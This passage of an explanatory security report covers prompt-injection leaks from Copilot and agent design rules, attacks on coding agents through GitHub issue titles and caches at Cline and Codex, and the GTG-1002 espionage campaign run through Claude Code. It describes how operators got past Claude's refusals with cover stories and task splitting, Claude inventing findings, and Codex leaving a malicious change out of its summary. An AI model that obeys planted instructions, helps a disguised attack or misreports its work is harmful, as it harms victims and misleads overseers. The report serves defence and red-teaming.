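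In June 2026 another security company, Varonis, announced a new way to get data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's search page, which took instructions from a web link as well as from the user. The victim had to click the link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so it didn't look suspicious. Copilot then searched the victim's email and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such images harmless, but it took effect only when the reply was complete, and by then the browser had already fetched the image. The data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list and would fetch an image from any address.

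Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Even so, about a year after EchoLeak, Copilot could again leak data through an approved Microsoft service that fetched web addresses on behalf of others. Varonis recommends checking every approved site for this behaviour, which would also have applied to Teams.

### Three powers that shouldn't meet

Five days after the EchoLeak announcement, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" published a rule for avoiding such leaks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three powers that are dangerous in combination:

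- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find something worth stealing and send it. Removing any one of them stops the attack. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Reddy and Gujral describe prompt injection before EchoLeak as largely theoretical. That is hard to reconcile with Willison's list, although the earlier attacks may have depended more on what the victim did.

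Willison distrusts products that claim to detect injections. He writes that vendors often advertise a detection rate of 95%, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep sending different emails until one gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

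- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

C is broader than Willison's third power because it also covers an agent that deletes files or spends money without sending any data out. If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions.

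Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's email. Its developer could remove A by letting it read messages only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no private data, or restrict C by having the user approve each message to a new recipient. An agent may also change its properties partway through a task, for example by researching something on the open web and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

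The shop's refund agent has all three properties: it reads strangers' emails, can see order records and can pay money. The shop can't stop reading customers' emails, but it could have one model turn each email into a short form with an order number and a reason. Ordinary software would then look up the order and decide on the refund. Fraudsters could still lie on the form, but they couldn't use it to get another customer's address as long as the software accepts only those two entries and never returns personal details.

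Both rules depend on finding every way data can leave the system. A developer applying the Rule of Two to Copilot might have concluded that it lacked C, since it couldn't send email, and approved the design. Willison counts loading an image or showing a link as external communication. In Meta's travel assistant example, the agent can visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. That restriction would have helped against EchoLeak, which needed Copilot to construct an address.

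### Taking the decision away from the model

Another approach lets an agent keep all three powers and uses ordinary software to control how they combine. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental part of the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether its source is trusted and by how private it is. If the agent combines pieces, the result gets the strictest label of each kind. Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES checks the labels against that tool's rules.

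In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a bug report from the public that contains a planted request to publish a file of passwords. The model follows the request and opens the file. The software then treats the session as containing private data and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. The developer can instead set the software to ask a person for approval. This protection works even though the injection has already manipulated the model.

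By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model, which sees only a reference to it. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools reads it and reports back, and the software labels that report as untrusted too. This separates control (the choice of what to do) from data (the material the agent works on). CaMeL, another defence by system design, also separates the two, and Willison called it "a promising new direction" in April 2025.

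FIDES might not have stopped EchoLeak without extra work by the developer. It checks the agent's tool calls, but Copilot's data leaked when a browser displayed an ordinary reply. The developer would have to treat displaying an image as another way of sending data. They would also have to label each source of content, because FIDES treats anything a tool returns without a label as trusted and public. If they forgot to label outside email, FIDES would trust it, repeating the original mistake. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default for unlabeled content.

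Controls enforced by ordinary software can also fail, because they guarantee only what their rules cover. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. EchoLeak got past both kinds. The classifier was probabilistic. The browser's list of approved sites was deterministic, and the browser enforced it exactly as written, but the list was wrong.

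### What the limits cost

One objection to the rule is that people want agents because they combine these powers. An assistant is much less useful if it can't read a stranger's email, check the calendar and reply. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the rule restricts. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its own rule, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

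The usual compromise is to require human approval. Evoke Security (2025) objects that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails", and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, which seems likely if an agent asks fifty times a day. Approval works better when it is rare or already part of the task. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

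Labels could make approval requests rarer, because FIDES interrupts only when a tool's rules conflict with what the agent has read. But hiding untrusted text requires a second model, and the main model has to work from summaries. Once untrusted text enters a session, everything after it counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text, so a long task could run into more and more blocked actions. Microsoft doesn't say how many tasks agents fail to finish as a result. Progent, the permission system that Narisetty and colleagues tested, sharply reduced the share of tasks completed under attack, but it works differently from FIDES, so this result is only a rough guide to how much such designs reduce task completion.

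The objection is much weaker in EchoLeak's case. Copilot's users needed it to read their email and files, but few needed it to load images from addresses it had just generated, so removing that ability would have made almost no difference to them. Willison says vendors have fixed almost all such leaks this way, by blocking the route the data took out and leaving the model unchanged. This doesn't help people who connect tools from different companies themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination. He advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

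The trade-off is real for agents whose job is to send messages or spend money. A company can limit the damage from a successful attack, as with the £500 daily cap on the shop's refunds, and then decide whether the agent is worth the remaining risk.

### Whether anyone expects a cure

In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post responding to Meta's article, praised the wording and criticized some people at Anthropic and OpenAI for still saying the problem could be fixed. Gruss thinks a long-term solution is possible but would require fundamentally redesigning either the models or the applications around them to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data.

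The 2026 sources mostly recommend planning for injections that succeed. Microsoft's account of FIDES says modern models are good at resisting obvious attempts, but an agent "only has to be wrong once". OpenAI's August 2026 guide for businesses, *Agent security in the enterprise*, tells security teams to verify whom an agent acts for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. This caution is consistent with OpenAI's own view of GPT-5.6's robustness and with the successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon by Kurakin and colleagues.

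Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. Training has made injections less likely to work and may continue to do so, so one could reasonably expect assistants to ignore most planted instructions eventually. But a company whose assistant reads strangers' emails alongside its acquisition plans needs something closer to a guarantee, and for now that has to come from limits on what the assistant can do.

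## Attacks through the software pipeline around coding agents

EchoLeak put a company's own data at risk. A prompt injection against a software project's coding agent can also harm people who have never used the agent, because the attacker may be able to change a program they install. Many projects now run coding agents in the automated systems that test and release their software, and some of those agents read text that anyone can submit.

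### From a stranger's comment to a user's computer

A typical open-source project depends on six things.

- Repository: the project's files and their history, usually on the website GitHub.
- Issue tracker: a page where anyone with an account can report a fault. Outsiders can also propose a change to the code, known as a pull request.
- Automated build: jobs that test and package the code. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for this, starts a job on a temporary computer at a set time or when something happens, such as a new issue. A file called a workflow defines each set of jobs. Jobs can save files in a shared cache so that later ones run faster.
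- Stored credentials: the passwords and tokens that jobs use. A token is a long string that lets whoever holds it act for the project.
- Package registry: a public store of finished software. Many JavaScript projects use one called npm.
- Users' machines: the computers that install the software, often through automatic updates.

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software before it reaches users, who then install the attacker's code from a source they trust. A package can include a script that runs during installation, and GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* warns that these scripts have the same permissions as the user's account, including access to files and cloud credentials.

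Coding agents now answer issues, review pull requests and repair failing tests. In *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues counted about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action in September 2026, along with 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. The agents they studied hold a token for the repository and can post public comments and run shell commands. Agents on developers' computers may have more access. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent followed a repository's ordinary-looking set-up instructions and gave an attacker control of the machine, with the developer's privileges.

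### How Cline's issue helper could reach its releases

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new GitHub issue. They let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and let Claude run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days and later described it in *Clinejection*.

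The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write part of the agent's instructions. Khan tried this on his own copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his commands every time. The attack may have worked so reliably because Khan's text looked like an ordinary set-up step and was in the prompt itself.

Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that the maintainers had taken one precaution by giving the issue job a token that could read the code but not change it. This would have limited the damage if the token had been the job's only connection to the rest of the project. But GitHub let all jobs on the main branch share a cache, and the job that published Cline's nightly test version took some of its files from there. Nothing checked the files at this trust boundary, so an attacker who controlled the issue job could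 replace them, and the release job would then run the altered files with access to the publishing tokens.

The tokens were also too powerful. Khan found that the ones for nightly versions could publish official versions too. Cline told him that official releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone holding the npm token could bypass Cline's release process and upload a package directly.

Someone did steal the npm token. Khan found failures in the nightly release job that showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He calls the issue helper the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear where the thief started. Audit logs may not settle the question, because GitHub documents no entry for cache writes, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

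### Warnings before and after the theft

Khan and Rizwan agree on the main dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | The security company Aikido publicly describes this type of misconfiguration |
| 21 December | Cline adds the issue helper |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries a developer, the chief executive and the security address again, and gets only a ticket number |
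| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release job fails in suspicious ways |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked every old publishing token |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old npm token to publish an unauthorised version, 2.3.0 |

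Cline left the report unanswered for 39 days and then removed the flaw in half an hour, so the delay had little to do with how hard the flaw was to fix. Had Cline responded in the first four weeks, it would have removed the flaw before the first suspicious failure. Khan's post probably didn't cause the theft, because the suspicious failures came about a week before it and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Publishing was still a risk, since it told other attackers where to look.

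Cline's second mistake was deleting the wrong npm token while replacing the credentials, which left the exposed one active. Staff checked an npm page that showed no active tokens for the organisation, but that page didn't list the exposed token. Cline treated the job as finished despite the anonymous message, which specifically warned that the check was wrong. After the attack, it admitted that it should have investigated more carefully.

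### Four thousand downloads

Cline CLI 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected could be lower, since automated systems also download packages. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

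The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That is fair for what users received, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start its background service, but it understates what the thief could have done. With the same token, the thief could have delivered a program that steals passwords. The tokens for Cline's editor extension were also exposed until 9 February, and Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs. Rizwan reports that an audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

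### The same theft without AI

Six months earlier, attackers had stolen an npm token from Nx, a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, traces the theft to a job that checked pull request titles. The job pasted each title into a shell script, so any commands in the title would run. It also had permission to change the repository, because Nx had kept an old GitHub default. The attackers used that permission to make the publishing job run a script that sent them the token.

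| Question | Cline | Nx |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| What do they want? | Unclear, since they installed a harmless program | Passwords, keys and private code |
| What can they reach? | The title of an issue | The title of a pull request |
| Which assumption do they break? | An agent with a read-only token can't affect a release | A title is only text |
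| What harm follows? | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised version | More than 2,000 leaked secrets, and thousands of private repositories made public |

The figures for Nx's harm come from Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a software-monitoring company.

AI accounts for only one difference between the Nx and Cline attacks, the entry point. Nx's programmers could fix theirs by passing the title to the script as data, much as the shop's website does with a customer's name. Cline's programmers had no equivalent fix, because Claude reads the title and the maintainers' instructions as one text. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a script injection has to be valid code, while text aimed at an agent only has to get the agent to act on it.

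The other faults behind the Cline incident are older. Attackers have poisoned build caches without AI, and projects have long given tokens more permissions than they need. Attackers also still use ordinary script injection. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a press report of at least 83 malicious posts to 61 repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The researchers behind that report found evidence that commands in the posts had run in two cases.

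According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, Khan posted publicly about the flaw roughly six hours after Nx introduced it, and the Nx team tried to remove it the next day. But the security company Socket explains that the faulty workflow survived in outdated branches, which are older copies of the code in the same repository. The attackers used it two days later.

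Once it was running, the Nx malware tried to use Claude and Gemini tools already on victims' computers. People disagree about how much such tools add to the risk. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team built a malicious software component that rewrote the instruction file of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then altered the user's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this doesn't significantly raise the risk from a compromised component. OpenAI is right that the attacker could already run code, but a developer who relies on the agent's summary is now less likely to notice the change.

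### How common the weakness is

Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows that use AI and judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable. They used a program to trace where outsiders' text can go, then reviewed the results manually, and didn't attack the live projects. They chose 187 previously unknown cases to report to maintainers first, but 102 of these were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw. When they wrote the paper, they had received only 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

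One workflow on their list labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository, and OpenAI acknowledged the report about it. In November 2026 Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, announced that they had used the same workflow to gain control over what OpenAI could publish as its official Codex package, which has millions of downloads a month. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes much the same route as the one Khan found at Cline, from an issue to a cache to npm. Unlike at Cline, the researchers also had to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain whatever the agent runs.

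Large vendors don't always treat these reports as urgent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and colleagues got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal credentials. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent critical. GitHub at first called the flaw in its agent a known design limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500.

### What would have stopped the attack on Cline

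A maintainer can start by listing everything an outsider can write that an agent will read. For Cline, this list would have put "issue title, any GitHub user" beside "shell commands". The list alone wouldn't have blocked anything, but a maintainer who saw those two entries together would have found it hard to approve the workflow. Issue text was the source of 86.5% of the exploitable cases Wang and colleagues found.

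Other entry points are easier to miss. In 419 of the 496 cases, an outsider could influence the model's answer, which a later script then used. An agent may also load an instruction file from the pull request it is reviewing and treat it as if the project's owner had written it. Isbarov and colleagues tested this on live GitHub workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all four attacks placed in ordinary issue or pull-request text, but both attacks placed in an instruction file succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction-file attacks too, but with only five runs of each attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 43%.

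Live testing matters here because a simulated computer doesn't contain the credentials that a real job leaves exposed. AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used to test many of the twelve published defences, wrongly classed 10 of 14 working attacks as safe.

Giving each agent the least authority it needs would have stopped the Cline attack at the first step, if the thief did enter through the issue helper. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and perhaps add a label or comment, which doesn't require a shell. Cline could also have let only trusted users trigger the agent, but that would have defeated the agent's purpose, since strangers write many of the issues. Isbarov and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off for agents that review pull requests.

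| Protection | Ordinary reviews that still worked, out of 5 | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Not leaving the repository token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Both of these, plus removing instruction files | 4 | 2 |
| All of these, plus ignoring untrusted contributors | 3 | 0 |

The first protection takes one line and had no downside in these tests. Restricting tools doesn't stop an attacker who only wants the agent to overlook a flaw in the code, because the agent needs no tools to do that.

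Keeping publishing credentials out of the agent's reach would have contained the attack even if Claude had obeyed the malicious title. At Cline, this required both keeping the tokens out of the issue job and keeping the shared cache out of the release job. Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with tokens that can't modify the official package. GitHub has since fixed part of the problem for everyone, announcing in June in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that jobs outsiders can trigger may no longer write to the main branch's cache. A trusted job that handles outsiders' text can still pass the attack on through the cache.

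Both Cline and Nx have replaced their npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named workflow without a stored token. With this system, the attacker on 17 February would have had no old token to use. But an attacker who takes over the release job can still publish through it. In one 2026 attack that used no AI, someone poisoned a cache and published malicious versions of 42 packages, all with genuine certificates of origin. Trusted publishing has also had faults, and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports one from October. Nx therefore also requires a person to approve each release with a second authentication step, which would stop a hijacked job from publishing unnoticed.

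Rehearsing revocation would have prevented the unauthorised release even after the theft. In a rehearsal, the team would list every publishing token, revoke one on a quiet day, and then try to use it. Doing this with npm might have shown the team that the organisation's page doesn't list every token. Cline now tests the credential itself instead of relying on a dashboard. Repairs to faulty code can be tested in the same way. If Nx's maintainers had tried the attack against their old branches after the repair, they would have found that it still worked and had two days to fix it.

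## A real attacker: the espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025, the attackers were users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and directed it to break into the systems of companies and governments that may never have used it. This differs from prompt injection, which turns an agent against the people who run it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the attackers GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people it has seen abusing AI. Nearly all public information about the campaign comes from this report and a blog post with the same title.

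### Who did what

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and says the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state backed the group, but its report doesn't include the evidence.

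The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins, without giving a number or naming the victims.

The attackers built a program that ran each attack by sending tasks to many copies of Claude. Once it was running, they stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

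| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Named the organisation | Very little |
| Looking around | Very little | Mapped the systems of several targets at once |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attempt | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them |
| Going further | Approved access to especially sensitive systems | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened |
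| Taking data | Approved what to take | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Very little | Documented the attack so that other operators could continue it |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use, and the group's own code mainly connected them to Claude.

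### How the group got past the safeguards

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the group disguised its attack. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Their framework also divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave each one to Claude without revealing its wider purpose.

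The cover story and the division of the work into separate tasks reinforced each other. The story gave each task an innocent explanation, because a penetration tester with a client's permission does much the same work as a thief. Dividing the work hid the evidence that would have contradicted the story.

A customer who splits a £150 refund claim into two claims of £75 to stay under a shop's limit is using the same trick. A rule that checks one claim at a time will pass both, however carefully the shop writes it. To catch the split, the shop has to add up the claims on each order.

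A safeguard can detect attackers better by considering an account's tasks together than by judging each one alone. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that each of ten tasks is twice as common among attackers as among honest users. Seeing one task changes the odds to 1 to 5,000, which is far too weak a reason to block anybody. If the tasks were independent, seeing all ten would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring them to about 1 to 10, which would justify having a person look at the account.

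In practice the tasks aren't independent, because an honest penetration tester may do all ten in the same order. A monitor therefore needs other evidence, such as which organisations the account is targeting and whether they agreed to a test.

### What wider monitoring adds

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with a smaller version of this problem when they built a classifier that reads an answer together with the request. Monitoring a whole session can also reveal the order of the tasks: a survey of a company's systems, then a search for weaknesses, then passwords, then data. But GTG-1002's framework tracked the attack outside Claude and combined results from multiple sessions, so even a monitor that read a whole session might have seen only part of the attack.

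Monitoring an account over days can show how many organisations its user is investigating and how heavily the account is used. Anthropic reports request rates that no human team could match. It also reports that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen material. Comparing accounts may also reveal that the people behind several of them are using the same tools on the same targets.

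After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early. It also said it was developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts or machines. It hasn't published how often its monitoring catches attacks or flags honest security testers, so outsiders can't judge how well these measures work.

Wider monitoring takes time, because a pattern appears only after several requests. In this case, Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed over its access to some victims to other teams. Monitoring also depends on knowing whose traffic it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole API keys, the strings that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer's account. One hacktivist's software rotated through stolen keys so that the attack blended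 in with the real owners' traffic.

Attackers can also divide their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Each company would then see only part of the pattern, even if it monitored its own accounts perfectly.

### Compared with the attacker in a jailbreak test

The five questions have these answers for GTG-1002.

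1. Who is the attacker? A well-funded group that, according to Anthropic, works for the Chinese state.
2. What do they want? Secret or commercially valuable information from organisations they have chosen.
3. What can they reach? Claude Code, their own framework and tools, and whatever the targets have exposed to the internet. They can't change Claude or its safeguards.
4. Which assumption do they break? That a harmful project will include a request that looks harmful.
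5. What harm follows? Stolen data, and continuing access to the victims' systems.

Most jailbreak tests imagine somebody else.

| | Attacker in a typical jailbreak test | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer to a forbidden question | Information from another organisation's computers |
| Patience | A few messages, or some hours of attempts | Work that continues over several days from saved records |
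| Tools | A chat window | A custom framework, standard hacking tools and many copies of Claude |
| Tolerance of model errors | Low, if the attacker is a novice | Fairly high, because the group can check the results |

The two differ in patience only by degree, since participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty spent thousands of hours in total on their attacks. The difference in goals matters more for testing. A test that counts how often Claude refuses requests for forbidden information could give it a perfect score even if Claude would complete every task in a disguised break-in. The group also didn't need a universal jailbreak, only a story that suited its own tasks.

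Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Such errors matter less in hacking than in the weapons projects that FAR.AI and Anthropic had in mind, because a hacker can check a password by trying it, while a novice can't easily check a step in a chemical process.

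The errors still slowed the group down, because it had to check all of Claude's reported findings. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Relying on it as a safeguard would be risky, though, since developers are trying to make models more accurate for everyone.

### What the sceptics doubt

Some security researchers called the report "made up" or exaggerated, according to a BleepingComputer article copied in the AI Incident Database. The Stack quotes a security consultant, "Kostas T", who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The researchers' main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, nobody outside the investigation could check the story or find out whether they were a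 victim.

The researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the practical effect on defenders should be almost none, because existing detection systems would probably recognise the open-source tools. In an Ars Technica article, also in the AI Incident Database, he said the attackers weren't inventing anything new.

In its report, Anthropic agrees with him about the tools and argues that the group gained speed and scale by having a model operate them, which wouldn't require a new technique. Anthropic also says it gave information to affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some people may have evidence that the public hasn't seen. Sharing it privately is a reasonable way to handle victims' secrets, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word.

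The claim about autonomy is harder to defend. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent experts doubt it, and the report's own figures have at least three problems.

- The 80–90% has no clear unit. Anthropic applies it to "tactical operations" in one place and to the whole campaign in another. The people who spent time building the framework and choosing targets might account for a larger share of the campaign than of its tactical work.
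- Speed is weak evidence of autonomy. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate rules out a person typing each request, but an ordinary program could send requests to Claude that fast while following a plan that people had written.
- Work isn't the same as useful work. If Claude spent an hour producing passwords that didn't open anything, that hour would still count towards its share.

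The campaign probably took place much as described, since Anthropic can see its customers' activity and inventing an entire campaign would be a strange risk. But the percentage shouldn't be treated as a measurement. It is an estimate by a company that sells the model and that used the same report to argue that defenders need Claude.

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses part of the criticism. It lists indicators for several groups, names the malware that one of them used, and links that group's attacks on hotel wifi to a method Microsoft described in July. But The National (2026) quotes an X user who still dismissed the new report as more claims that "cannot be verified".

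### Whether the pattern held in 2026

Just before GTG-1002 became public, AI seemed to play a smaller part in attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, found attackers adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by its threat-intelligence group, still described gains in productivity. The next edition, in May, described use of the models on an "industrial scale".

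Anthropic's September report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It claims that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar frameworks. The cases include:

- a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt it until they couldn't;
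- a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations;
- a lone French-speaking hacktivist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics;
- a criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, took the API keys it held, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

The criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. The attack is still a warning to red teams, because a system that tests AI can also read text from strangers while holding valuable credentials.

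People kept much the same role as in GTG-1002. They chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic cautions that more autonomy doesn't mean more harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious cases. It found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, only with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. But it chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are.

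Google was more cautious that month, saying it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google did describe a suspected criminal who used a coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours.

That changed in November. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had found a framework, exploit_agent, that compares software before and after a security update, identifies what the update fixed, and attacks systems that haven't installed it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers fully automate both finding and exploiting flaws. According to ynet's *גוגל* (2026), an Israeli news report, the operators targeted French media, entertainment and education websites and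 apparently spoke Russian.

Google's claim goes further than Anthropic's about GTG-1002, whose operators approved each move from reconnaissance to attack. It deserves similar caution because Google announced a security product alongside it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, said attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. That is close to Beaumont's view that the techniques aren't new, though Hultquist concludes that defenders must use agents too.

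OpenAI's cases from 2026 look quite different. Its February report was mainly about scams and covert influence, in which AI was one tool among many. In October it banned Russian accounts whose users mostly asked ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the users took credit for events they hadn't caused. They had one real success, when they posed as a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist, which drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. The deception relied on persuading schools, and only a minority of the group's work was AI-generated material.

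GTG-1002's methods have therefore spread among hackers, but they aren't representative of misuse in general. A company that tested only for autonomous hacking would miss other misuse, such as propagandists using a model to edit their writing.

### Turning cases into tests

Red teams can use threat intelligence to correct their guesses about attackers. Anthropic says it feeds the findings of each investigation back into its detection systems, and that it added GTG-1002's pattern to its wider security controls. Google says its responses to abuse include classifiers, protections within the model and disabling accounts.

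The companies publish few details of this process, but a single case can suggest a test scenario, a detection rule and an account check. The table gives invented examples based on three of Anthropic's findings.

| What attackers did | Test scenario | Detection rule | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed permission and divided up a break-in | Spread the tasks over several sessions, against an invented company's network | Flag tasks that together amount to a break-in | Ask for proof that the target agreed to a test |
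| Used stolen API keys | Mix a simulated attack into a test customer's normal traffic | Flag a sudden change in what a key is used for | Contact the owner and replace the key |
| Reworded a request after an objection | Repeat the request in neutral terms | Compare new requests with earlier refusals | Review what the account did next |

The third finding comes from a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. An operator used Claude to score the staff's articles, partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed this out, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, but the operator then switched to claims from anonymous sources, so a test that stopped at the refusal would have recorded a success and missed the workaround.

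Anthropic first identified this operation through a tip from outside investigators, then built automated detection based on how the account had behaved. Outsiders can see things that a model's developer can't, such as what a radio station broadcasts, but the developer may see an operation while people are still preparing it.

Counting refusals is a poor way to score a test in which the attack is split into separate tasks. It would be more useful to record how many tasks the model finished before the monitoring intervened, and whether the simulated thief already had the data by then. The team should also run the same monitoring on legitimate penetration testers and count the false alarms.

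Tests based on real cases have their own bias, because they include only attackers who got caught. GTG-1002 drew attention because its attack was sustained, and a group that worked in short bursts from many accounts might look more like ordinary customers. Attackers can also learn what to avoid from the published reports. A team that replays GTG-1002's exact cover story will soon have another fixed test, like the ones that made the twelve published defences look strong. The Russian espionage group's agents revised their malware each time a security product detected it, so a realistic test would let the simulated attacker learn from being caught and try again.

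## Whether more attacks find more failures: public contests and automated attackers

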